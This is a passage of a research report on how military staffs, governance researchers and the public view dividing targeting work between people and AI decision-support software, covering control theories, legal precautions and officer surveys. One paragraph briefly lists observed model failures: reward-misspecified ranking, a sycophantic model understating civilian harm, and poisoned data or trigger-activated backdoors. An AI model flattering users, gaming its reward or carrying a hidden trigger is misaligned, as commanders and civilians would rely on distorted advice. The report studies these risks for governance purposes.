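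Tracing fails in strike B if the commander, who expects to answer for the strike, reads the score as a probability, and the developer, who knows that it measures resemblance, expects the staff to verify it. An hour's instruction might fix this by teaching the commander what the score means, but the score would be no better at telling a grain store from a command post. Training can therefore fix tracing without improving the other condition.

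The theory is more permissive than many campaigners would like. It does not require the person who satisfies the tracing condition to be the commander, or anyone to decide close to the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with Roorda, who argued that NATO's targeting procedures could provide enough control without an operator at the final stage. But they caution that a procedure can require a commander to assess a machine without making the commander able to do so. They also accept that a system under full human control can serve a bad end. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack meets both of the theory's conditions.

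How reliably the system must respond and whose reasons count are still open questions. Two officers could agree that the software flags one in every twenty grain stores but disagree about whether that counts as tracking.

### From weapons to decision support

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) apply meaningful human control well beyond weapons in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. Their example is software that labels contacts as friendly or hostile, because those labels may lead people further down the chain to use force. They define meaningful human control as people being able to make all the moral decisions, with enough time and information, while machines make none. A machine may still carry out a decision that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does.

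They also distinguish control by when it happens. Prior control, such as setting the threshold for the target list, leaves time for reflection but relies on older information. Real-time control, such as the commander's approval, uses current information but may leave no time to think. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible early and keeping the ability to adjust them later.

Taken literally, van Diggelen and colleagues' definition is too strict for decision support. It rules out "any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome", but every ranked list influences the outcome, and one that did not would be useless. The researchers concede that no sharp line separates carrying out a decision from making one. For an AI-DSS, the harder task is separating acceptable from unacceptable influence.

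In Marijan's *Q&A*, a 2025 interview, the political scientist Anna Nadibaidze said that many researchers had turned from "killer robots" to how people work with AI in tasks that involve force. She added that decision support's role is hard to follow because it can inform a decision indirectly as well as directly. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the user may become a "passive approver" of recommendations. They give states three options: bring decision support into the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three, so the choice will depend on political appetite.

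### Who sets the options

The gap in US Directive 3000.09 has prompted a more pointed argument from Rosen and Anderson-Samways. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, they reject the presumption that software preserves human judgement as long as it only advises. The software combines more data than a staff could read and returns a ranked list or a few courses of action, which the staff cannot independently verify under time pressure. The person then chooses among options that the software has selected and framed, so such tools, in their words, "structure the decision space before the human enters it". *The Autonomous Conductor*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, calls the long-run effect "cognitive compression".

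In their memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways the frame could be wrong without any visible malfunction. Software that developers reward for the wrong thing might put easily confirmed, low-value targets ahead of important ones. A sycophantic model might play down expected civilian harm because its users want to strike. An enemy might tamper with training data or plant a behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider it plausible that they could also occur in military operations.

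The best reply is that staffs have always framed commanders' decisions. A commander who never hears of a building is in the same position whether a captain or a program left it out. Software can also raise an option that a hurried staff would miss. In the memo's example, a target is about to move and an analyst asks for options using only aircraft already overhead. The software warns that the available bomb has a larger blast radius and updates the civilian harm estimate, so the commander and the lawyer can weigh the target's possible escape against the added risk to civilians.

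Shaping the options is not a defect in itself, but one program may leave out the same kind of building in every headquarters that uses it, whereas officers differ in what they leave out.

The memo's remedies include a named person accountable for each engagement, a legal review of the software, faithful and readable records of the model's reasoning, and careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage. This review of targets would bring back much of the work that armies adopt these tools to avoid.

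### Agency shared between people and machines

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, thinks "control" is too narrow a word. Like the loop terms, it draws attention to the end of the process, where a human may be merely "ornamental". She prefers "agency", the capacity to make choices and act. She argues that when people work with AI, agency is distributed, arising from the interaction and belonging wholly to neither side. How much room is left for human choice depends on how the two work together, and she considers leaving more to the machine less troubling in data processing than in target nomination.

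In her account, this has two consequences. First, the person may remain the official decision-maker while having little influence, and so take the blame for failures that began elsewhere. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Second, habits become norms. If every headquarters approves strikes in a minute, a minute will come to seem appropriate, even though nobody decided that it was.

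Article 36 (2016) gives reasons to resist the vocabulary of distributed agency. It warns against slipping into treating machines as agents, because machines only run processes and only people apply the law. If agency is spread across a network, everyone in it has an excuse. Bode argues that international law needs human addressees and that governance should keep people capable of exercising their agency. The two views are compatible if distributed agency describes how a decision came about and not who is to blame for it. But then it cannot identify the person who should answer for the depot, and tracing is better suited to that.

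Bode's approach is more useful for deciding where to intervene. She leads the AutoPractices project, and *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) sets out the project's definition of human agency. A person must be able to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect how the system is used. The commander in strike B meets the third condition because they can refuse the strike. With a single page and five minutes, they probably don't meet the first, and it is doubtful that they meet the second.

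The project looks for chances to protect these abilities at nine stages of a system's life, from before development to review or retirement. Its proposals come from surveys and interviews with military, legal, technical, academic and civil-society experts. By July 2025 the project involved 47 people. Some of the ideas are quite concrete:

- Designers build in ways to check an output against other sources and to challenge it.
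- Buyers write contracts that let users demand changes at no extra cost if the system's performance drifts and human control weakens.
- Testers examine how people behave with the software, as well as the software alone.
- Commanders slow the tempo when they can. One participant called this "tactical patience", while another made an exception for fast incoming threats.

Another participant called for attention to "human-human-machine interaction". This would include cases where the analyst, lawyer and commander each assume that someone else has checked the depot.

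The project chose participants for their expertise and asked open-ended questions, so it is a good source of ideas. But it does not report how many people supported each practice or which professions they came from, so it can't show whether officers and campaigners agree on them.

### Speed, volume and the duty to take precautions

The legal argument rests largely on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The advocacy group Article 36 (2016) reads "those" as people and concludes that each attack needs its own human legal judgement. It fears that militaries will stretch the word "attack" until one judgement covers a long series of strikes. Decision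 support could have a similar effect if a commander approved forty target nominations in a single decision.

Dorsey and Bo argue that the speed and scale of AI-enabled targeting, system errors and users' cognitive biases can together undermine precautions. In a submission to the United Nations, Dorsey, Bo and colleagues note that armed forces use these tools in several phases of targeting, including developing and prioritising targets, analysing capabilities and executing the mission. An early mistake can therefore pass through several steps that look like separate checks.

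Increasing the number of nominations can leave staff with more errors to find and less time to check each case. A staff with ten hours for checking has ten minutes for each of sixty nominations, but only one minute for each if software raises the number to six hundred. If 10% of nominations are wrong, the number of wrong ones rises from six to sixty. Even if the software halves the error rate, the staff has thirty to find, with a tenth of the time per case. The army could truthfully say that its nominations had become more accurate, even though people living in the area faced five times as many mistaken nominations.

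The software does not force the army to do this, however. The army could keep the list at sixty and spend the hours saved on checking. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn of CSET writes that handing technical detail to machines ideally frees people for larger choices, such as compliance with the law of war. Commanders decide whether their headquarters uses the time that way. Bo and Dorsey, quoted by Project Ploughshares, describe an opposing pressure, a bias towards acting even when waiting would turn out better.

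Defenders of these tools also have a good legal argument. Because the duty is to take *feasible* precautions, better information can raise the standard an army must meet. If software can find the unlisted clinic beside the depot, an army that has it but doesn't use it may be taking fewer precautions than it could. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists potential humanitarian opportunities alongside the legal and ethical challenges.

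Critics doubt that armies will achieve the benefits. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts the claimed benefits with reporting from Gaza that tools built to generate many targets contributed to greater civilian harm. Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* warns that a technology marketed as accurate and fast can give destructive attacks a "guise of protection". This warning is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that the tools fail to protect anyone. A fair test would compare equal numbers of strikes planned with and without the software, since a more accurate tool can still contribute to more deaths if an army uses it to attack more often.

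HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a research centre in The Hague, argues that fast, large-scale decision support could make militaries rely more on the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a preset number of expected civilian casualties used in deciding how to handle a proposed strike. It could also strengthen the "illusion of precision" around such numbers. If the cutoff were five, a strike on the depot at three in the morning, with two expected casualties, would fall below it before anyone had weighed the command post's military value. Defenders of cutoffs can reply that a number is easier to record and challenge than an officer's impression, which is true as long as the staff treats the number as the start of the discussion.

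### Objections from within the field

Kahn agrees with Bode that placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but draws a different lesson. Kahn argues that militaries have never insisted on direct human control of every tool, and that adding it can overload people under stress and cause accidents. For example, when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably. The Navy instructs pilots in its manual to "attempt to remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. Kahn would put more effort into testing, doctrine and training, where armed forces have unusual power over the people who use their systems.

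The example shows that more human involvement is not always safer. But a catapult launch has a clear measure of success, the crew learns within seconds whether it worked, and developers can test the computer over many similar launches. An analyst who mislabels a grain store may never find out. Kahn's case is therefore strongest for tasks such as spotting vehicles, where developers can check the answers, and weaker for deciding whether an attack is worth the civilian harm. Reliable machines also encourage inattention in the people monitoring them.

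Wood and colleagues object to the target of much of this criticism and want critics to specify the kind of system they mean, in particular by separating intelligence processing from target nomination. Processing tools can take over analysis without taking over the gravest decisions, whereas nomination tools let people hand off the choice of who might live or die. An argument against nomination tools may therefore have little bearing on processing tools. The AutoPractices survey illustrates the problem with imprecision. It left "systems" undefined so that participants could answer from experience, and as a result some of its proposals concern weapons, some concern decision support, and some could apply to either.

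Still, armies connect these tools. In the depot case, software that detects vehicles feeds software that ranks buildings, so an error in processing leads to one in nomination. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of system can make the same mistakes and that they differ in what their output is for. To make a useful criticism, a critic has to identify the function and trace its output to the next person or program that relies on it.

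### Which claims evidence could change

Some of these claims set a standard, so no experiment could refute them. Examples include Article 36's view that pressing a button without awareness is not control, and the demand that someone both understand the system and answer for it. Other claims predict how people will behave, and many arguments in the field combine both kinds.

| Claim | Conceptual part | Testable prediction | Finding that would count against it |
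|---|---|---|---|
| Tools shape the decision | Any ranking favours some options over others | Staff with a ranked list consider fewer alternatives than staff without one | They consider as many, or more |
| Agency is distributed | Agency arises from the interaction | Analysts' judgements shift towards the software's, even when they think they decided independently | Their judgements are the same with and without it |
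| Volume weakens precautions | What the law counts as feasible | As nominations per analyst rise, analysts catch a smaller share of the wrong ones | The share holds steady |
| Tools protect civilians | How to weigh the error rate against total harm | With the number of strikes held steady, staff with the tool misidentify fewer targets | They misidentify as many, or more |
| Training protects better than a final approval step | How much direct control people should keep | Trained users catch more errors than untrained users who must approve each output | They catch no more |

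Researchers can also examine tracking and tracing, once someone has chosen a pass mark. For tracking, a developer could replace the military vehicles in recorded footage with grain trailers and see whether the depot's score falls. For tracing, researchers would have to ask the commander what they think a score of 0.87 means, and ask each staff member who they think will be held accountable if the building turns out to be a farm.

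## Surveys of officers and cadets

Surveys of military personnel have mostly asked how far people trust or support a technology that the researcher describes in a few lines. This is broader than testing a mental model directly, for instance by asking a commander what a score of 0.87 means. Respondents have to imagine the system, and they might act differently with a real one. But several surveys varied how much control the human kept, so they give some idea of which division of work officers say they prefer.

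Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has produced much of this evidence. The most detailed study, Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The US military draws its future generals and admirals from these officers. Trust here means choosing to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably.

### How a conjoint survey works

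In a conjoint survey, respondents rate descriptions that differ in several features at once. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI-based technology against an opponent of similar strength. The officer then read nine profiles of the technology and rated their trust in each version from 1 to 5. A computer chose the features at random. One profile might describe an airborne strike system with maximum precision and full autonomy that kills about 20 civilians, saves one or two soldiers, contributes a lot to the mission, is unregulated and is also used by the French military.

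The random choice lets the researcher isolate the effect of one feature. Profiles with full autonomy and profiles with mixed human-machine control have, on average, the same mix of other features, so a difference between their ratings comes from the type of control. A feature's marginal mean is the average rating of all profiles that share it. The average marginal component effect is the change in rating when one feature switches from a baseline to another level, averaged over all the other features.

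Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from mixed control to full autonomy lowered the average rating by .09, from .68 to .59. On the original five-point scale, the average fell from about 3.7 to 3.4.

| Feature | What varied | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space | About .65 for each |
| Purpose | Strikes and several non-lethal uses | Intelligence collection .68, protection .66, strikes lower |
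| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | .59, .62 and .70 |
| Control | Manual, mixed or fully autonomous | Mixed .68, full autonomy .59, manual in between |
| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 upwards | .47 at the highest level |
| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards | .58 at the lowest level |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | .67 when high |
| Regulation | None, US or international | International .67, US .66, none about .09 lower |
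| Other adopters | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia | About .65 for each |

The article's main text does not give the number of respondents. Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024), an earlier account of the survey, reports nearly 100 officers and over 800 ratings. The repeated ratings make the averages more precise, but they still come from about a hundred people. Lushenko calls them a convenience sample that does not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy. The officers were fairly consistent. They rated one profile both before and after the other nine, and their two answers agreed 87% of the time.

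### What the officers preferred

These officers rated manual operation second, below mixed control, and the difference was statistically significant. They seem to want the machine to do part of the work, rather than to keep as much human control as possible. But some may have rated manual operation lower because they saw little point in an AI system that a person has to operate by hand. In that case, the lower rating would reflect doubts about the product and be weak evidence of their views on human control.

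The article describes "mixed" broadly, as keeping a degree of human control, which fits both versions of the depot strike. An officer who pictured strike A, where staff handle the evidence throughout, could have given the same rating as one who pictured strike B, where the commander accepts a single proposal.

The written comments are a little more specific. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Strike B meets that demand because the commander's click is the final decision, even though the software has already discarded footage and labelled the building. Governance researchers such as Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about those earlier steps. One comment can't show how many officers place the human role at the end of the process, and none of the nine features distinguishes an early human check from a late one.

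The preferred type of control also depended on the task. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by .12, while mixed control raised it by about .1 for intelligence collection, communications relay and protection. That fits with allocating roles by function, although the officers were reacting to whole missions rather than steps within one.

Civilian deaths affected trust the most. Trust at the highest level of harm was .31 lower than when the system killed no more than two civilians, more than three times the drop for full autonomy. But this comparison depends on the levels the researcher chose, and a survey that stopped at 22 deaths would probably have made civilian harm look less important. One officer said they would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. The legal test of proportionality instead weighs civilian harm against military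 advantage.

Officers in the survey also had facts that users of decision support lack. Each profile stated how many civilians died and how precise the system was. The commander in the depot strike has only a forecast of two deaths and a score whose meaning is unclear. The officers' trust rose with precision, as calibrated trust should, but they had read the precision in the profile and would have to work it out themselves in a headquarters.

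Lushenko stresses the effect of international regulation, which raised average trust by about .09 compared with no regulation. But US regulation raised trust almost as much, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The survey therefore suggests that officers prefer some regulation to none, but gives little reason to think they want international rules in particular.

A weaker result, significant only at the 10% level, links higher trust to the belief that Congress should approve military uses of AI. Lushenko suggests that such approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If this guess about motive is right, officers' trust depends partly on who else shares the responsibility.

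Lushenko concludes that officers can be sceptical of working with AI, but the averages look milder than that. Only the highest level of civilian harm pushed the average below .5, the midpoint of the scale. The averages also cannot show how far officers trust military AI in general, because each one includes some very odd profiles. The article itself mentions the possibility of a communications relay that causes civilian casualties.

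### Battlefield technology or strategic advice

In the scenario the officers read, the Army has adopted a technology during a war already under way. The features described include the platform that carries the technology and the number of soldiers it saves, and no political leader or senior commander receives advice from it. The 2026 article nevertheless presents the results as evidence about "strategic-level decision-making", such as deliberations over a crisis or the use of force abroad. The 2024 account says that the survey measured trust in machines "on the battlefield", which fits the scenario's wording better.

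Lushenko argues that the results carry over because senior officers must connect tactics, campaigns and strategy, and so may apply the same criteria at each level. This may hold for some criteria, such as precision. But the article also cites research in which service members distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and a companion experiment found that attitudes varied with the level of decision. Lushenko invites researchers who doubt the argument to add scenarios explicitly about deterrence or ending a war. Until someone does, it seems safer to treat the survey as evidence about fielded military technology.

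Its most relevant result for decision support is probably the high trust in AI for intelligence collection. But "collection" could mean steering a drone or deciding what the footage shows, and the person watching has a very different job in each case.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

The companion experiment, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), took place at the same two colleges in the same month. Each officer read one of five scenarios. Four combined a level of decision (tactical or strategic) with a type of oversight (human or machine). The fifth specified neither and served as the baseline. Officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

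Trust was lowest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, at 18.8% below the baseline, compared with 10.5% below for strategic decisions under human oversight. Lushenko places algorithmic decision-support systems in this second category, which makes it the closest of these American scenarios to an AI-DSS. The article emphasises that officers preferred it to the machine-run version. But they still trusted it less than the baseline technology, whose level and oversight they were not told, so human supervision did not remove their doubts about AI in strategy. This smaller drop is also less certain, since it was significant in only one of the two statistical analyses.

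Support followed a different pattern, with officers most supportive of tactical systems under machine oversight, at 6.5% above the baseline. They supported these systems significantly more than they trusted them. Lushenko calls this arrangement "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a human body, because the machine makes decisions and people carry them out. In the more familiar "centaur" arrangement, the human is in charge. The article suggests that officers support minotaur systems because senior leaders believe that shortening the time between finding and striking a target will decide future wars.

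Lushenko put it more strongly in a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, saying that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". This is plausible in a hierarchy, but the experiment did not vary what the officers' superiors believed, so it cannot show that culture caused the gap.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that support concerns whether the armed forces should have a system, while trust concerns whether it will work as expected. An officer can reasonably support a system without trusting it, because it may improve with testing or because an opponent already has one. One war-college officer in the conjoint survey would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it is a big part of the future. An officer with this view might check the system's advice carefully or might reject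 good advice.

The gap between support and trust matters for the division of work because supporting the purchase of a tool is different from relying on it. Suppose a commander backs buying the depot software but privately doubts its labels. The commander might assign two more analysts to check the labels, or might approve them anyway because everyone higher up has praised the system. The survey answers would be the same in either case, high on support and low on trust.

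Competition with other states may explain part of the gap, though the evidence is mixed. In the conjoint survey, learning that China or Russia had adopted a technology had no measurable effect on trust. A few officers felt less confident, and one pointed out that China might have developed countermeasures. In the companion experiment, however, officers who thought that foreign adoption obliged the United States to follow tended to report more trust. The conjoint result is better evidence because the information was randomly assigned, whereas the companion result is a correlation between two beliefs. It suggests that a rival's adoption does not by itself make officers trust a system, though it may still make them want one.

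Trust and support can also differ from judgements of legitimacy. In the podcast, Lushenko described a survey of US Army chaplains about drone strikes in which some respondents thought a use of drones was legitimate but supported it less. A questionnaire that measures only one of these attitudes could misrepresent what military personnel think.

### Cadets

In November 2023, nearly 500 cadets in the US Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students to become officers, took an extended version of the conjoint survey. Lushenko reports that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Lower accuracy implies more misidentified targets.

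The cadets' willingness to accept more errors for the sake of the mission is worrying if junior staff are expected to catch the software's mistakes. Analysts checking alerts are usually more junior than the commander who approves the strike, and they may look less hard for errors they are willing to accept. But the survey recorded willingness in a hypothetical war. Experiments, such as a 2025 study of target identification at West Point, are needed to test whether cadets actually follow wrong advice. The comparison also can't separate the effects of age and experience, because the cadets were both younger than the war-college officers and new to military work.

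Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined cadets' views in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which questions the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. Summarising the findings in the podcast, Lushenko said that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI in strategic decisions. Researchers would have to compare trained cadets with untrained ones to establish the effect of training.

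Sparrow warned against deferring to young people just because they grew up with computers. They may have learned from that experience that older people's fears were silly, but they may also have become "much less critical" of the technology than they should be. Adam Henschke, the third speaker, made a related distinction between how much people trust a system and whether it deserves that trust. None of these surveys can show whether the systems they describe deserve trust, because those systems do not exist.

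### Officers in Finland, Britain and Australia

The Finnish survey comes closer to the daily work of a headquarters. Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports the answers of 134 students on the General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025, 69% of those invited. These officers came from every branch of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard, and had typically served for ten to fifteen years. They rated their agreement with several statements and could explain their answers. The researchers asked them to assume that the law allowed each use of AI and that other NATO members had approved something similar, so the remaining objections were ethical and practical.

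One statement proposed that advanced AI could run precisely defined, limited operations by itself, "including giving orders to soldiers". This is close to minotaur warfare, which the American officers supported, but many of the Finnish commenters resisted it and wanted people to make decisions about lives, lethal force and legal liability. Some thought AI might give orders to autonomous systems but not to people, or might issue an order when there was practically no alternative. The wording may explain the difference from the American result, since abstract "machine oversight" is easier to accept than a computer giving orders to a soldier.

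Another statement was about whether officers could rely directly on an AI-generated common operational picture, the shared map of a battle. Many would do so only after enough testing, proof of reliability in practice and some understanding of how the system works. Others thought that the machine's picture would often be better than one made by people, but still wanted a human to interpret it. In that arrangement, the software assembles the evidence and a person works out what it means. This division is fairly clear but hard to keep in practice, because a map that marks a depot as a command post already contains an interpretation, and the officer reading it may not realise that there is still something to interpret.

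Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers' demand as a "human on the loop". Yet in many of the comments they describe, officers want people to have the last word, which is a human *in* the loop. If researchers and officers use the labels differently, a survey can report agreement on the human role when there is none. Turunen and Keinonen also argue that when a commander decides to use an AI-operated system, the decision remains with a human. An officer who wanted the last word on each strike would probably disagree.

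Opinion on limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring changed markedly in autumn 2025. By then, most respondents wanted the armed forces to use AI as widely as possible and thought that restrictions would give the adversary an advantage. Each course has different students, so the change may partly reflect who attended. It is still a reason for caution about the American results, because Lushenko's fieldwork dates from late 2023, before discussions about staff work routinely included language-model assistants. An officer who has since used one every day may now answer differently.

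There is less evidence on British officers. Miron and colleagues (2025) studied senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, and Lushenko reports that the officers weighed largely the same factors as the Americans at tactical, operational and strategic levels. This agreement lends some support to the conjoint results, but the two groups may still weigh those factors differently, for example when balancing civilian harm against mission success.

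Galliott and Wyatt (2022) reported on a 2019 survey of cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. According to Turunen and Keinonen's summary, the cadets wanted people to stay involved in decisions, and trust grew with understanding of how the systems operate. The questions concerned autonomous weapons. A cadet who wants to be able to stop such a weapon from taking its final action might still accept a ranked list of targets without looking at the footage.

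### How the public compares

A survey of civilians offers more direct evidence about decision support than most of the military surveys. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries, including Finland and the United Kingdom. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers sorted the uses by whether they involve lethal force and how much they automate.

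| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-lethal** | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifying potential targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

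In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and they rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. Its average rating was still at least 4, the middle of the scale, in every country except the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The article once gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale is 4.) The system in the example was defensive, and an offensive one might have been rated lower.

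Among the lethal uses, respondents supported AI that identifies targets more than AI that suggests attack options. Jungherr and colleagues attribute the difference to automation, but both uses are decision support as this report defines it. The target identification example also concerns future strikes, while the attack options example concerns an ongoing fight, so respondents may have been reacting to the lack of time for a person to think.

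Among the general attitudes the survey measured, belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support. Each extra point on that scale was associated with .45 of a point more support across the six uses. Willingness to use military force was second, at .17 of a point. Similarly, the war-college officers who thought force was necessary to maintain global order were more supportive of military AI.

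Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no relationship with overall support for the six uses, though it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system. Many people who object to autonomous weapons may therefore have no strong objection to targeting software. Campaigners who want to extend meaningful human control to decision support can't assume that public unease about autonomous weapons will carry over, and would have to explain what can go wrong when a person still approves the strike.

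Soldiers and civilians thus share a dislike of full autonomy in lethal force, but these surveys can't show which group is more permissive, because the officers rated their trust in a technology with known results while the public rated whether a use was appropriate. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same questions, as a few surveys of soldiers and civilian experts have tried to do. The samples also leave out most of the world's armed forces. The public survey covers China and Taiwan, but the officers and cadets all came from the United States and its Western allies.

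## Interviews and studies that compare the two groups

A researcher can learn little from ratings of trust and support about how a person divides work between humans and AI. An officer and a campaigner could both give the depot software 3 out of 5 while one imagines it marking vehicles and the other choosing what to strike. To compare their mental models, the researcher first has to get each of them to describe the role they imagine for the software.

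### Ways to measure a mental model

The most direct method is an allocation task. The researcher splits the depot strike into, say, twelve tasks, from steering the drones to approving the attack, and asks participants to assign each one to a person or to the software. Totals are a poor summary of the answers, because two participants who each give six tasks to people could still disagree about all twelve. The comparison has to go task by task, and it has to allow for luck. If both participants split the tasks evenly, they would agree on about half of them by guessing. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

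κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement on nine of twelve tasks is .75. With chance agreement at .50, κ = (.75 − .50) / (1 − .50) = .50, halfway between chance and full agreement.

To test whether people understand the software, which an allocation task doesn't do, the researcher can describe a scenario, change one detail and ask for a prediction. For example, the researcher can ask whether the score of 0.87 would fall if the vehicles were grain trailers. Someone who thinks the score is the probability of a command post will probably expect it to fall, while someone who knows that it measures resemblance to past examples will want to know whether trailers at night look like those examples.

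Concept maps are better at showing what people believe about each other. Participants draw boxes for people, programs and pieces of information, and add arrows to show who relies on what. A commander who draws one arrow from the footage to the analyst and another from the footage to the lawyer believes that two people check the identification independently. If the lawyer's arrow starts at the analyst's label instead, the commander believes there is only one check.

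Interviews let people answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into categories. Ideally, two researchers code the same transcripts separately and report how often they agreed. Mental models change with experience, and *Thought Bubbles* (2023), a study of how game players develop them, cites earlier work on measuring that change. A study could therefore have an officer do the allocation task before using the software and again after a month with it.

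In a fair comparison, interviewers would ask both groups the same questions about the same strike, with separate questions about who does each task now and who should do it. Otherwise, an officer may describe what doctrine prescribes and a researcher what they fear happens in practice, and the two will seem to disagree even though neither has described how the system is used.

No published study appears to have compared practitioners' and governance researchers' views on AI decision support. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) has a suitable design, since it gave the same target identification task to West Point cadets and to members of the public of similar age and education, but it was not designed to sample governance researchers. Any comparison of the two groups must therefore be inferred from separate sources, in which different people answered different questions.

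### The same questions, with pooled answers

One survey did include people from both groups. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) put the same core questions to military officers, civilian officials, and academic and technical experts. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Of the 350 people invited through professional networks, 111 completed the survey between April and July 2026.

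The researchers published only aggregated answers, so readers can't tell whether the officers and the academics disagreed, though the researchers remark that views differed by profession on whether AI's greatest opportunity is preventing wars or keeping the United States ahead. The sample also leans heavily towards people with government experience. All the respondents were based in the United States, and 87% had worked for its government, for a median of ten years.

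The pooled answers still complicate the idea that practitioners fear delay while researchers fear haste. Asked about military AI, 62% of respondents put decision cycles too fast for human command among their top three concerns. Asked about defending against AI threats, 59% named slow response as a significant gap. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents gave both answers. The two answers are compatible, because a commander can worry about losing to a faster enemy and also about losing track of what their own headquarters is doing.

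Some written answers described a division of work. One respondent wanted people to concentrate on reasoning, context and wisdom while machines process large volumes of information. This is close to the Fitts list of 1951, except that Fitts assigned deductive reasoning to machines. Another respondent expected AI to combine sources into a single picture "far beyond the capabilities of humans", while a third insisted that a human analyst would have to check the system. Both could be right, but the analyst could then verify only individual claims, such as the position of a transmitter, and could not redo the whole synthesis.

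Only 56% of respondents would make lethal action without human authorisation a red line, while 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Strike B would not cross the red line on lethal action, because the commander authorises it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that their sample may over-represent people interested in AI risk. They used language models to help find themes in the written answers, then read the full responses to check the results. This method is reasonable for over a thousand answers, but the themes are less certain than the counts.

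### What people say in interviews

Interviews give fuller reasons, but interviewers have tended to recruit from only one of the two groups. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) draws on workshops and interviews with defence and national security experts and practitioners, held between November 2022 and June 2023. It describes software that filters data, finds connections, helps to identify and rank targets, and recommends a weapon, while people provide the inputs, test the software, and make the decisions. In its example from Ukraine, software has a more modest role, translating and analysing intercepted Russian communications so that analysts can spend their time on the key messages.

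On this view, the human role improves as the machine takes over tedious work, and the main failure is being too slow. The Atlantic Council quotes Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, who said in 2021 that the service hoped automated target recognition would reduce the manual work of identifying targets and speed up decisions. But the participants did not want operators to trust the machines blindly. The paper calls for repeated experiments in realistic conditions so that operators learn where their machines fail.

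The paper starts from the premise that armed forces must adopt these tools or lose their advantage, so it is better evidence of how advocates see the work than of how sceptical analysts do. One interviewee, cited on software's ability to recover forgotten information, was an executive at Janes, which sells defence intelligence.

For *Toward a Balanced Approach*, Seraphin and Miles interviewed twelve experts from the commercial sector, the defence industry and academia, many of whom had held senior posts in government or the military. They chose people who had developed autonomous systems or helped write AI policy. The study was mainly about autonomous weapons, but several findings also apply to decision support.

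Seraphin and Miles used one set of questions for technology and another for policy. The technical set asked what was being lost "because of ethical/policy constraints", while the policy set asked whether there were success stories of policy influencing technology for the better. These questions are leading in opposite directions, so any contrast between technical and policy interviewees could come from the questions. The finding that interviewees were not hostile to policy constraints in principle is more convincing, because the technical question practically invited complaints.

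Both industry and government interviewees complained that policy debates rarely start from a realistic mission. They argued that the acceptable risk depends on the mission and that developers can never fully guarantee how a system will behave in extreme situations. They also emphasized data, since a biased training set can lead to a misidentified target. In the depot case, they would focus on the past command posts that the software learned from, which the commander never sees.

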